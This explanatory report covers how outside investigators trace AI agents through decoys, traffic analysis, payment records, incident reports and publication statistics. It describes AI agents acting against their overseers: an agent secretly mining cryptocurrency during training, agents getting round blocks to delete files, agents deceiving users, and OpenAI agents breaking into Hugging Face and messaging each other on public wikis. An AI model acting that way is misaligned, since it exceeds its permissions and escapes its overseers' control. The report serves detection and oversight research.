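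The 14 detections may also represent fewer than 14 attackers. They came from seven IP addresses, and six of the detections came from two addresses so close together that they probably belonged to one network.

The true share of agents among the attackers was probably higher, for several reasons:

- An agent that ignored the hidden instruction counted as a simple program. If only one agent in five followed it, the true number would be five times the number detected.
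- Slow agents could not pass the timing test.
- The decoys offered only one kind of login, and capable attackers may prefer more valuable targets.
- The method looks for agents acting on their own, so it misses people who use AI to write their attack programs.
- The total counts attempts instead of attackers. The busiest address alone made 156,368 attempts, so a few simple programs can make agents look rarer than they are.

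Some of the potential agents may be people, so their count is not a strict minimum. If about one attempt in a million comes from an agent, even one mistaken detection per million attempts would make about half of the detections wrong. The 3 confirmed agents are a safer minimum, although Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that the method needs larger tests.

Newer decoys depend less on hidden instructions. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents 15 techniques that exploit other weaknesses of language models. Some use honey-tokens, pieces of false information that expose an intruder who uses them. The techniques protected all 11 practice machines in the paper's test. This is evidence that the decoys work against the agents tested, but it doesn't show how many agents attack real systems.

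### What encrypted traffic reveals

Network carriers can't read encrypted traffic, but they can measure it. AI services usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, and each piece contains one or more tokens (words or parts of words). Encryption hides the text but hardly changes its length:

$$\text{size of encrypted piece} = \text{size of original piece} + \text{constant}$$

A carrier therefore sees a sequence of sizes and delays that depends on the answer. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), of Microsoft, tested whether this sequence was enough to identify the topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each one to 28 models up to 100 times. They also asked 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic and tested them on versions of the money-laundering question left out of training.

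McDonald and Bar Or projected the results to a network where only about one conversation in 10,000 is on the target topic. They estimated that a carrier could find 20% of the target conversations without false alarms for 17 of the 28 models, but could find 50% without false alarms for only 8. For four other models, if the carrier had to find 50%, only 10.5% of the conversations it flagged would be on the topic.

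The drop from 100% to 10.5% suggests that the test was small, because one false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the total, would produce exactly that figure. A perfect result therefore seems to mean no false alarms in about 2,340 conversations, which is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate as high as 1 in 780.

At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce about 13 false alarms, while the target conversation would have a 20% chance of detection. Fewer than 2% of flags would be correct. The real share could be anywhere between that and 100%, and McDonald and Bar Or advise reading their projection conservatively. The leak is real, but the test was too small to show how well the method would work on such a rare topic. OpenAI and Microsoft have since changed how they send answers, which makes the classification less accurate.

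Traffic patterns can identify which agent someone is using. An agent that searches the web, waits for a tool and then sends an image produces a different pattern from one that only writes text. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded the traffic between users and 50 specialised agents. Their classifier identified the correct agent 86.7% of the time. When they added agents that were not in its training data, its typical score fell from above 0.85 to above 0.80.

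These conditions were favourable because the researchers chose prompts that made each agent use its special functions. In ordinary use, an agent for writing emails may get a question about health and answer it like any chatbot. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a larger benchmark that identified the underlying model with 97.7% balanced accuracy, a measure that counts every model equally, however rare. That figure can't be applied directly to real traffic. If one connection in 1,000 used a particular model, a classifier that missed 2.3% of those connections and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others would be correct in only about 4% of its flags.

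Both studies examined traffic between the user and the AI service. Even a perfect classifier of that traffic would show only that someone was using a certain agent, not which websites the agent visited or what it did to them.

### The privacy objection

Any carrier that searches encrypted traffic for agents also collects information about the people who use them. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes earlier work in which researchers reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses from encrypted traffic and inferred the topic of 53%. McDonald and Bar Or warn that governments could use such methods to find people who discuss political dissent.

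Zhang and colleagues showed that a person's choice of agents alone can reveal their occupation. They sorted occupations into 12 groups and simulated 3,306 users in jobs where AI is common. Their method's top three guesses included the correct group 73.9% of the time. Random guessing would achieve 25% if the groups were equally common. For 49 real participants, the method's rate was 69.1%.

Encrypted-traffic analysis is likely to be better at profiling people than at exposing a particular agent. A carrier can watch the same customer for months and combine many weak signals, while an investigator looking for one agent's brief visit may have only one signal. The method can therefore threaten privacy despite its many false alarms, which would also put innocent users under suspicion.

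Server logs raise a smaller privacy problem. A website already logs which pages its visitors request, but recording every mouse movement to catch agents means recording people's movements too. Signatures are the least intrusive method, since they can identify the company that provides an agent without identifying its user. Meunier and Major advise against tying a signing key to an individual.

### Firewall alerts at Alibaba

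A hosting company can sometimes tell what an agent is doing from where its traffic goes. Researchers at Alibaba reported such a case in *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper about training an AI agent to write and run code. Alibaba Cloud's firewall sent alerts that their training servers were probing the internal network and producing traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining.

The researchers first suspected an outside attacker or a mistake in the firewall settings. But the alerts kept returning, so they compared the alert times with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with periods when the agent was running code. The agent had opened a connection to an outside machine and used the servers' chips to mine cryptocurrency, without being told to do either. No sign of this had appeared in the usual measures of training progress.

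The firewall detected the mining, but the researchers needed their internal records to trace it to the agent. An independent hosting company with the same alerts could have told that a customer's servers were mining cryptocurrency. It would have had little reason to suspect an AI agent, because intruders often use hacked servers for mining.

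## Following payments made by or for AI agents

The agent in Alibaba's experiment took computing power that nobody had assigned to it, but most agents run on computing that somebody pays for. An agent that works for weeks may also need a rented server and accounts with other companies. Even an agent with its own money depends on these suppliers. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that an administrator can still shut down the server it runs on.

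Each payment leaves a record, but the payment method determines who can read it.

| Payment method | Who records the payment | What an outsider can read |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | The banks at both ends | Nothing, without legal powers or a leak |
| Card | The card's bank, the card network and the seller | Nothing, without legal powers or a leak |
| Cloud account | The cloud company and the account holder | Nothing, unless one of them shares the bill |
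| Public blockchain | Many computers that keep copies of one ledger | Every payment, but not the payer's name |

A company can also pay for all its agents through one account, so even a complete bank statement may not show which agent spent what.

### How blockchain tracing works

An entry in a public blockchain gives the amount, the time and the addresses of the payer and the recipient. An address is a string of letters and digits, and whoever holds its secret key can spend the money held there. Anyone can create thousands of addresses for free, so an investigator first has to work out which ones have the same owner.

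On Bitcoin, the usual rule is that addresses that fund the same payment probably share an owner. Suppose someone has 3 coins at one address and 2 at another, and wants to pay 5. A single payment can draw on both addresses, but it needs a signature from each address's key, so one person probably holds both keys. If one of these addresses later funds a payment together with a third address, the third probably belongs to the same owner too.

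The rule fails when strangers deliberately combine their payments. Mixing tools such as Wasabi arrange this so that an observer can't match the coins going in with those coming out. The rule also helps little on Ethereum, where a payment normally comes from one address, so investigators look for other links, such as a shared source of funds.

None of this reveals a name, which usually comes from an exchange, a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money and generally has to check its customers' identities. If stolen coins reach an exchange, it can freeze them and tell the police whose account received them.

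### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. They had tampered with the software that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so the staff unknowingly signed away control of a wallet. According to the security company Hacken, researchers identified the first addresses within 18 minutes.

Five days after the theft, the FBI blamed North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). It listed 51 addresses that had held stolen money and asked exchanges and other companies to block transactions from them, but it didn't give its evidence. Arete's *Suspected North Korean Actors Pull off the Largest Crypto Heist in History* reports that two tracing companies, TRM Labs and Chainalysis, were highly confident in the attribution because the thieves' wallets overlapped with wallets they already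 tracked as North Korean.

The shared wallets are good evidence, since an unrelated thief would have little reason to use the same ones as North Korean hackers. But this evidence depends on the companies having identified the older wallets correctly. Their agreement also counts for less than two independent findings, because both companies used the same ledger. Anyone can use the ledger to check that stolen coins reached the FBI's 51 addresses, but not to confirm that North Koreans held the keys.

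The stolen money was much easier to trace than to stop. The thieves laundered at least $160 million in the first 48 hours, according to CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation*. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that 68.6% of the money was still traceable, 27.6% had "gone dark" and 3.8% was frozen, ForkLog reported. Most of the untraceable money had gone through mixers.

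Although the stolen money could be traced, little of it was recovered. In August 2026, Bybit (2026) reported that $48.4 million had been recovered and another $30.5 million frozen, together about 5% of the theft. *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity* (Owen and També, 2026) cites a statement by an international sanctions monitoring team that all the money had been converted to cash by September 2025. Bybit's figures suggest that "all" is an exaggeration, though perhaps a small one.

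The ledger also doesn't show when stolen coins change owners. Owen and També describe how North Korea sometimes sells them at a discount to outside launderers. Investigators infer the sale from a change in the pattern of payments, or from the coins mixing with the proceeds of unrelated frauds. An address that received Bybit's money months after the theft may therefore belong to someone who took no part in it.

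The Bybit theft was the largest cryptocurrency theft at the time, but North Korean hackers stole far more from Binance in October 2026. The US Department of Justice announced steps to forfeit over $1.1 billion of the more than $6 billion Binance is trying to recover, in *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026).

### What an x402 payment records

Some AI agents now pay on public blockchains too, mostly through a standard called x402. A purchase works like this:

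1. The agent requests a paid resource, such as a set of data, and the seller's server replies with a price and an address.
2. The agent signs an authorisation to pay, usually in USDC, a cryptocurrency worth one dollar.
3. An intermediary called a facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

When a payment is recorded on a public blockchain, anyone can read the payer's address, the recipient's address, the amount and the time. The agent's request to the seller isn't recorded there, so outsiders can't see what the agent bought or whether the seller delivered it. Nothing on the blockchain shows who controls the payer's address or whether an AI model is involved.

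In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the 136.7 million x402 payments made on the Base blockchain from September 2025 to June 2026. The payments totaled $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each on average. The researchers grouped wallets that shared an unusual source of funds or had suspiciously similar addresses, then checked whether the money ever left the group.

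| What the ledger showed | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| A wallet paid itself, or the money circulated in a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Payer and recipient were in one linked group that was not fully closed | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| The recipient was outside any group linked to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within two seconds. Another operator used 337 wallets to make 31.6 million payments to a single address, which sent 98% of the money back to the wallets' original funder. This cost the operators almost nothing because the facilitators paid the fees. Public rankings listed services by their number of payments, which gave operators a reason to inflate the count. When the largest facilitator began charging on 1 January 2026, the number of payments collapsed, although some operators were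 also winding down around then.

The return of the money is better evidence of fake trade than the usual signs, such as identical tiny payments at regular intervals from wallets with one funder. That pattern would look suspicious on an ordinary market, but a company's genuine agents might pay in exactly this way. Even a group of linked wallets isn't proof of fraud, since a business could be managing them for real customers. Ling and colleagues therefore give only a range for genuine trade, from the $187,861 that demonstrably reached a listed service to the $20.3 million that they couldn't show to be fake.

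Other counts of x402 payments differ widely. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) found 91.5 million transactions on Base, while *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found 11.6 million payments worth $639,049. The ledger doesn't label x402 payments, so each study had to identify them from a list of facilitators' addresses, and the studies used different lists and methods.

A public register of agents may not be enough to identify which agent received a payment. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a register that had 173,473 entries on three blockchains by May 2026. On those blockchains, only 3%, 4% and 15% of entries had a valid registration file with a live service behind it. The researchers could link a payment to a particular agent only if it went directly to a wallet that exactly one agent had declared as its own at the time. Several agents often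 share a wallet, and some payments go through a common holding account that hides which agent will receive the money.

x402 records have thus exposed people who inflated payment counts. They haven't shown what any particular AI agent did with the things it bought.

### Telling an AI agent's wallet from a bot's

Simple trading programs used blockchains long before AI agents did, and most classifiers can't tell the two apart. Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Does My Transaction Fail?*, sorted accounts on the Solana blockchain into bots and humans, starting from 200 accounts they had labelled by hand. In a check of 194 accounts, the classifier got 188 right (96.9%). That is a good result for detecting automation, but the classifier gives the same label to a bot that follows fixed rules and one that runs on a language model.

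One commercial screening system has a category for AI agents. Korolev (2026), in *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale*, reports that the system caught 78.5% of 10,007 Ethereum addresses with that label when set to flag the top 0.1% of all addresses, which is about 323,000 on Ethereum. The 7,900 or so labeled addresses it caught are a small part of what it flags, and nobody knows how many of the others are false alarms. More importantly, the 78.5% is not a detection rate for AI agents, because Korolev's own audit found that most of the supposed agents were exchange routers and trading bots.

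Ling and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise fake payers by their behaviour. Seven people judged each of 500 payers, and 438 received a clear majority label. Among these, the best model caught 84% of the payers labelled fake and, by its published scores, wrongly flagged about 19% of those labelled genuine. A majority vote of three models then flagged 88% of the 457,400 payers in the bottom row of the table above. A model that catches 84% of fakes should flag only about 84% of payers even if all of them are fake. The error rates from the sample probably don't hold for this larger group, so 88% is a weak estimate of the share that are fake.

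Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, started instead from projects that advertised AI investment agents. Four of the ten projects they examined had public wallet addresses. They could follow those wallets' trades, but they could not verify for any of the four whether software had made the trades by itself or a person had approved each one. Showing that an AI agent controls a wallet requires evidence from outside the ledger, such as the agent's own messages about its trades.

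### Records of card payments

Card companies and technology firms have designed records that would identify agents more directly. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed statements, called mandates, to record what the user authorised and what the agent agreed to buy. Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol that October. In it, an agent signs its requests to a shop, much as in Web Bot Auth.

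A mandate could be much better evidence than an x402 payment, because it connects a purchase to a user's instructions. But these records are held by the user, the shop and the payment companies rather than on a public ledger, so an outside investigator would need cooperation from one of them or a court order. The schemes exist to make purchases trustworthy and settle disputes, and using their records to expose an agent's misconduct is so far only a possibility.

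### Bills for stolen computing

Some people run agents on computing that somebody else pays for. They may use a leaked key (a secret code that charges AI model use to its owner's account) or an AI server that its owner has left open to the internet. The owner's bill may be the first sign of this.

If a small company's AI bill jumps from $100 to $3,000 a day, the cause could be a stolen API key, a new project or a program stuck in a loop. Theft is much more likely if the extra use came at night from a key that no employee was using. Even then, the bill doesn't show what the thief's agent was doing.

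An agent's requests to its model can show what it was told to do, because they include its instructions and its work so far. The security company Zenity set up decoy AI servers around the world and recorded nearly 10,000 attack attempts. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes an intruder who used a decoy to run Strix, an autonomous hacking agent, against a real French shopping website. Strix's instructions were to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. Repeated commands to retry suggested that a person was also steering it.

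Another group moved a system of five sub-agents to a decoy after its paid credits ran out. Error logs showed that the group had set up the decoy as a backup for its normal AI supplier. A third intruder accidentally exposed a program that searched the internet for other open AI servers.

These recordings are direct evidence of what agents were doing, and Zenity obtained them without help from the people running the agents. A real victim could collect the same evidence if its server saved the requests. The decoys can't be used to estimate how common such agents are, because they attract only people who look for open servers. Zenity also sells protection against such agents.

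Attacks on other decoys suggest that stealing AI access has become a business. Techzine reports that Pillar Security, another security company, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, about 972 a day, in a campaign that resold the stolen access. A session is one visit by an attacker, so the figure doesn't show how many thieves or agents were involved.

### Checking who rents the computers

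Cloud companies could make agents easier to trace by verifying who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, and to report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A year later President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement, and by mid-2025 the department had not issued a final rule.

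The reporting requirement would have missed most agents anyway, because it covered the training of large models, and running an agent takes only a few chips. Identity checks would be more useful. If a website's server log led to a rented machine, the cloud company could tell the police who had rented it. But a shell company can pass an identity check with genuine papers, and if an intruder has hijacked someone's account, the cloud company will have verified the victim's identity, not the intruder's.

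## Measuring agents' activity from user reports, published text and incident statistics

Payment and identity records mostly stay with the companies that hold them, but people who use AI agents often publish what the agents did, for example by posting screenshots of otherwise private work. Outsiders can collect these posts, and can also look for the effects of AI in published writing and official statistics.

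### Collecting users' reports from X

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected reports of AI systems that had deceived or disobeyed their users. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and the UK AI Security Institute funded the project. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that the system's user or developer did not intend. Their count also includes behaviour that showed only concealment or only an unintended goal, since either could be a precursor to scheming.

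They screened the posts in four stages:

1. They searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used a word for misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep any borderline case. It kept 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. For a score of 5, the post needed a transcript or screenshot, and an ordinary error had to be a less plausible explanation than misbehaviour. 895 posts scored 5 or more.
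4. The researchers merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, which left 698 incidents.

The 183,420 posts are therefore candidates, and only about one in 200 passed the next stage. In a typical incident, a coding agent that was blocked from deleting files found another way to delete them. Most of the harm was small or easy to repair. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, so a slightly stricter threshold would have removed about three-quarters of them. One incident, in which an agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, scored 8, and none scored 9.

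Merging matters because a single story can produce many posts. One agent's deletion of a user's emails accounted for 112. The merging wasn't perfect, though. The researchers counted five posts about the coding tool Replit, listed in the paper's appendix, as five incidents, although two were follow-ups to events already on the list and another was a round-up of several agents' mistakes. A few such errors make little difference to a total of 698.

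### How far to trust the scores

Two experts scored 52 posts to test the method. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77. So the model judged these posts about as well as a person would. But 52 hand-picked posts are far too few to measure the model's false-alarm rate across the 183,420 posts it had to sort.

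If the model wrongly passed one irrelevant post in 1,000, about 180 of the 895 incidents would be false alarms, including about 31 of the 65 in the first month and about 53 of the 319 in the last. Genuine incidents would then have risen from 34 to 266, almost eightfold, while the recorded count rose about fivefold. A steady error rate would therefore inflate the total but hide part of the proportional rise.

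Some reports may also be fake. Anyone can edit a screenshot, whereas a link to a shared conversation leads to a copy on the AI company's site. Even then, the user may have steered the model into misbehaving earlier in the conversation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues instructed the scoring model to penalise jokes, promotions and deliberate provocation, but they acknowledge that some false reports probably remain.

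### Did agents misbehave more often?

The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold between the first and last 32 days. To check whether this was only because people were posting more about AI, the researchers compared the rise with two other counts from X.

| Count | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
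| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves a rise of about 2.9 times. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the daily counts. Incidents grew by about 47% a month without adjustment, and the published coefficients imply about 27% a month after adjustment for both kinds of post. More posting therefore explains a good part of the rise, but not all.

Neither adjustment measures how much people used agents. Companies released several popular coding agents during these five months, and OpenClaw, a free program for running agents, also appeared. If, hypothetically, one agent session in 100,000 led to an incident that somebody posted, and sessions grew from 6.5 million to 31.9 million, posted incidents would rise from 65 to 319 without any change in how agents behave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have the number of sessions, which AI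 companies have for their own products.

Changes in what users notice and post are also hard to rule out. When a story about a disobedient agent spreads, other users learn what to look for and post their own examples. Merging removes repeats of the original story but not these new reports. Coding agents also produce a written record of their commands, and a screenshot of that record is more convincing than a complaint about a chatbot. The rise is good evidence that the number of well-documented incidents reaching the public had grown, but weak evidence that any given task had become more likely to go wrong.

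Later figures from the same think tank support this caution. Its Loss of Control Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) put the increase in its headline. But July's rate of 9.9 incidents a day was about the same as the 10.0 a day recorded in February and March. If the method stayed the same, reports had fallen by about half by June and then recovered.

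The observatory considers its total an underestimate, because it counts an incident only if someone notices it, recognises its importance and posts it. Eastern Eye reports that software developers posted most of the 2026 cases. Agents that work in hospitals or schools could therefore behave quite differently without affecting the count much.

### METR's collection of incidents

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In June 2026, it listed 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

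METR chose 18 of the incidents as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions involving cheating that it found in its own tests. Companies shared another two anonymously, and the other 24 come from public documents, with 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference is evidence that Anthropic publishes more than OpenAI about its agents' misbehaviour, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often.

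METR has the full transcripts of its own tests, which are better evidence than a cropped screenshot. But much of the list depends on what companies choose to disclose, so it isn't an external trace.

In 25 of the incidents, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. It never effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, but this is only mildly reassuring because an agent that succeeded in erasing the evidence would be the least likely to be listed. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept quiet about. The collection helps identify kinds of misbehaviour, but its count of 44 doesn't measure how often they occur.

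### Estimating AI use from word frequencies

An investigator can count all published documents, including those whose authors never mention AI, whereas incident reports cover only what someone chose to report. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues (2024) measured how many scientists write with chatbots by tracking words that chatbots overuse, such as "delves".

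The researchers predicted how common each word would have been without chatbots. For 2024, they took its frequency in 2022 and added twice the rise from 2021 to 2022. If the word had become rarer, they used the 2022 figure unchanged, which kept their estimates cautious. The excess, which is the actual frequency minus the predicted one, is a lower bound on the share of AI-assisted documents, because assisted documents that lack the word or would have contained it anyway add nothing to the excess.

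Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, improved the method. They fitted a straight line to each word's frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to 2025. Let *f* be the share of documents that contain the word, *h* the share that would contain it if people had written them all unaided, *a* the share of AI-assisted documents that contain it, and *β* the share of documents that are AI-assisted. Then:

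$$f = (1-\beta)h + \beta a$$

Nobody can observe *a* directly, but it can't be more than 1. Substituting 1 for *a* gives the smallest possible *β*:

$$\beta \ge \frac{f-h}{1-h} \ge f-h$$

The word "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, compared with 33% projected from the trend in earlier years. The difference means at least 17% of abstracts were AI-assisted. The stronger bound is 25% (0.17 / 0.67), because 33 of every 100 abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, and AI could add the word only to the other 67.

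Counting a single word gives a low figure because many assisted abstracts don't contain it. The researchers therefore counted abstracts that contained at least one of a set of words, drawn from 379 that chatbots use unusually often. If nearly every assisted abstract contains one of them, *a* is close to 1 and the lower bound is close to the true share. But if the set is too large, nearly every human-written abstract will contain one as well. In simulations, the estimates were within 2 percentage points of the correct answer.

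They applied the method to about 1.2 million open-access papers:

| Period | AI-assisted abstracts | Full papers with some AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9% | 19% |
| 2024 | 31% | 52% |
| 2025 | 53% | 77% |
| December 2025 | 68% | 89% |

A full paper counts toward the 89% even if AI edited only one part of it, so the figure is not the share of text that AI wrote. Among random 255-word passages, the December figure was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for descriptions of methods.

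The prediction is the main weakness, because by 2025 the line extended three years beyond its data, and people may have started to copy chatbots' vocabulary or to avoid it. If people's own use of "these" had risen to 38%, the bound from that word would fall from 25% to 19%. Surveys are a useful check because they don't depend on word counts. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which more than 70% of researchers said they used AI for help with writing.

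None of this distinguishes agents from chatbots, because a paper that an agent wrote by itself may contain the same words as one whose author asked a chatbot to correct the grammar.

### Why word frequencies cannot convict one document

If 68% of abstracts are AI-assisted, the first formula implies that about 58% of the assisted ones contain "these", compared with 33% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The word's presence in an abstract raises the probability of AI assistance from 68% to 79%, and its absence lowers it to 57%. Someone who accused every author whose abstract contained "these" would be wrong in about one case in five and would miss 42% of the assisted abstracts.

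Most of that 79% comes from the base rate. For papers whose first author worked in Britain, the estimated base rate for 2025 was only 28%. With the same likelihood ratio, an abstract from that group containing "these" would have a 41% chance of being AI-assisted.

A rare word such as "delves" is stronger evidence but seldom appears. The 200 rarest words on the list together gave a lower bound of only 11%. In a large collection, the researchers can subtract the number of documents in which people would have used the words anyway, but they can't tell which documents those are.

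### Japan's breach reports

Statistics on computer break-ins are a less direct signal, because people broke into computers long before AI agents existed. Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, published these figures for 2026 in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, a table of data breaches caused by unauthorised access:

| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
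| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate of breaches in October was five times September's. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the breaches to attackers with AI tools, but gives no count. An investigator would need to rule out several other explanations before blaming agents.

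One attack can produce many reports. The regulator notes that a company and its contractor may both report the same event. If every October event had produced two reports, there would still have been 26 events a day, so double reporting alone can't explain the jump. But a break-in at one cloud provider could lead hundreds of its customers to file reports.

The dates are also misleading because the table counts reports by when the regulator received them. Companies must report within three to five days of discovering a breach, but they may discover it months after the attack. On 7 October the regulator published a warning about large leaks, *大規模な漏えい等事案を踏まえた対応について（注意喚起）*. If the warning prompted companies to check their systems, some October reports may concern attacks from the summer.

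Poor security is another possible cause. 梅林 (2026), in *政府、相次ぐ情報漏えいで事業者に注意喚起 「基本的な対策が不十分」な事例を複数確認*, describes a warning that Japan's National Cybersecurity Office issued on 5 November. The office thought attackers had probably used AI to find targets and break in, partly by combining flaws that looked minor on their own. It also found outdated software, badly configured websites and intrusions through suppliers. Most of these weaknesses presumably existed in April too, so they don't explain why reports rose suddenly in October, though a newly discovered flaw in widely used software could.

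Other counts help assess only some of these explanations. Leaks disclosed by Japanese listed companies also reached a record in the first ten months of 2026, according to ScanNetSecurity's *上場企業の個人情報漏えい事故 過去最多更新* (2026). Both counts probably include many of the same breaches, so the second is not independent evidence. In South Korea, breach reports in 2026 were more than double the previous year's, according to 유's *올해 개인정보 유출신고, 작년 건수 2배 넘어* (2026). That makes a purely Japanese cause, such as the regulator's warning, less likely to be the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out a flaw in software that both countries use.

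Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had more direct information about how attackers worked, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop on 24 November 2026. It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. The report makes AI a more plausible cause of the Japanese rise. It also means that investigators may not be able to tell an agent from a human hacker by the method of a break-in, and would have to look at its speed and persistence instead.

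Even if AI caused the whole increase, the statistics wouldn't show whether people had directed the agents or whose models the agents ran on. The count also leaves out undiscovered breaches and, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), financial and telecommunications firms.

### When an effect identifies its cause

An investigator can attribute a change in a statistic to a particular cause if three conditions hold:

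1. Data from before the cause began predict what would have happened without it, and the observed figure is well outside that prediction.
2. The change has a distinctive form that other likely causes would not produce.
3. The change begins when the cause does, and the investigator knows that date from separate evidence.

Comparing with the baseline helps avoid mistaking an existing trend for something new. But several things may change at once, so the form and date of a change matter too. The rise in CFC-11 emissions met similar tests, since emissions had been predicted to decline and concentrations of the gas peaked when the wind came from one region.

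Chatbots' effect on scientific writing meets all three conditions. The baseline covers five years. A new disease would make words about that disease more common, but the words that became more common were general ones that fit any subject. Kobak and colleagues classified words as style or content without seeing the year in which each had become common, so they couldn't fit the labels to the explanation. The rise began in early 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

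The reports on X meet the conditions less well. The transcripts often show that an AI system was involved, but the baseline is only a month long. The rise in reports also coincided with new products, heavier use and more attention, so it can't be attributed to a change in agents' behaviour alone.

Japan's figures meet only the first condition. Reports in October were far above any earlier month, but the table doesn't show how the attackers worked or when each attack began. An investigator could learn more from the server logs of a random sample of the affected companies. If the logs showed that attacks at machine speed had become much more common just before the reports rose, agents would be a more likely explanation, although ordinary attack programs are fast too.

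## A complete search: the OpenAI agents found on public wikis in 2026

In late August 2026, researchers found thousands of messages that AI agents had written to one another on a nearly abandoned German wiki. The agents were OpenAI's, and the company had told the public nothing about them. Outsiders could read what these agents wrote, whereas Japan's breach statistics could not show who or what was behind the attacks.

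*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd, Kitts and Larsen, 2026) reports about 18,000 posts on several sites. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, led the work and published its method and data along with its conclusions, so others could check the investigation and repeat it elsewhere.

### How the researchers searched

In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Von Arx and colleagues wondered whether other agents had left traces on the open internet, and they tried several ways of looking. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, quotes their description of the search that worked:

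1. They started with a hypothesis about the agents' limits. An agent that is allowed to read web pages but not to post on them might still manage to leave text on a few kinds of old or unusual website.
2. They asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, what kinds of software those might be. Its list included "Forums, bulletin boards, early wikis".
3. They used a script to ask about each kind in more detail. Among wikis, Kimi's second suggestion was UseModWiki, a program more than 20 years old.
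4. This led them to DSEwiki, a wiki for German-speaking programmers, where they found the posts.
5. They collected the edit histories, rebuilt the pages that a moderator had deleted, and published a searchable copy.

They used Kimi partly because the leading closed models refused to help with some of the work, according to a post by Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, reprinted by eChai Ventures. Kimi's list narrowed the whole web to a few kinds of site that people could search, much as journalists used the blank squares on Baidu's map to decide where to look for camps in Xinjiang. The list was not itself evidence that agents had visited any site.

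The researchers could rebuild all but a few of the deleted pages because DSEwiki keeps a copy of every edit longer than 64 characters. Another site, Fractal, keeps those longer than 100. Some shorter posts are lost.

DSEwiki also publishes its visitors' IP addresses, which most sites keep in a private server log. This gave the researchers evidence about who had read the wiki as well as who had written on it. Anyone who visited the wiki would also leave a public record, so the researchers put their copy on a separate site. They removed personal information from the copy, along with all legitimate human activity except the moderators' deletions of agents' posts.

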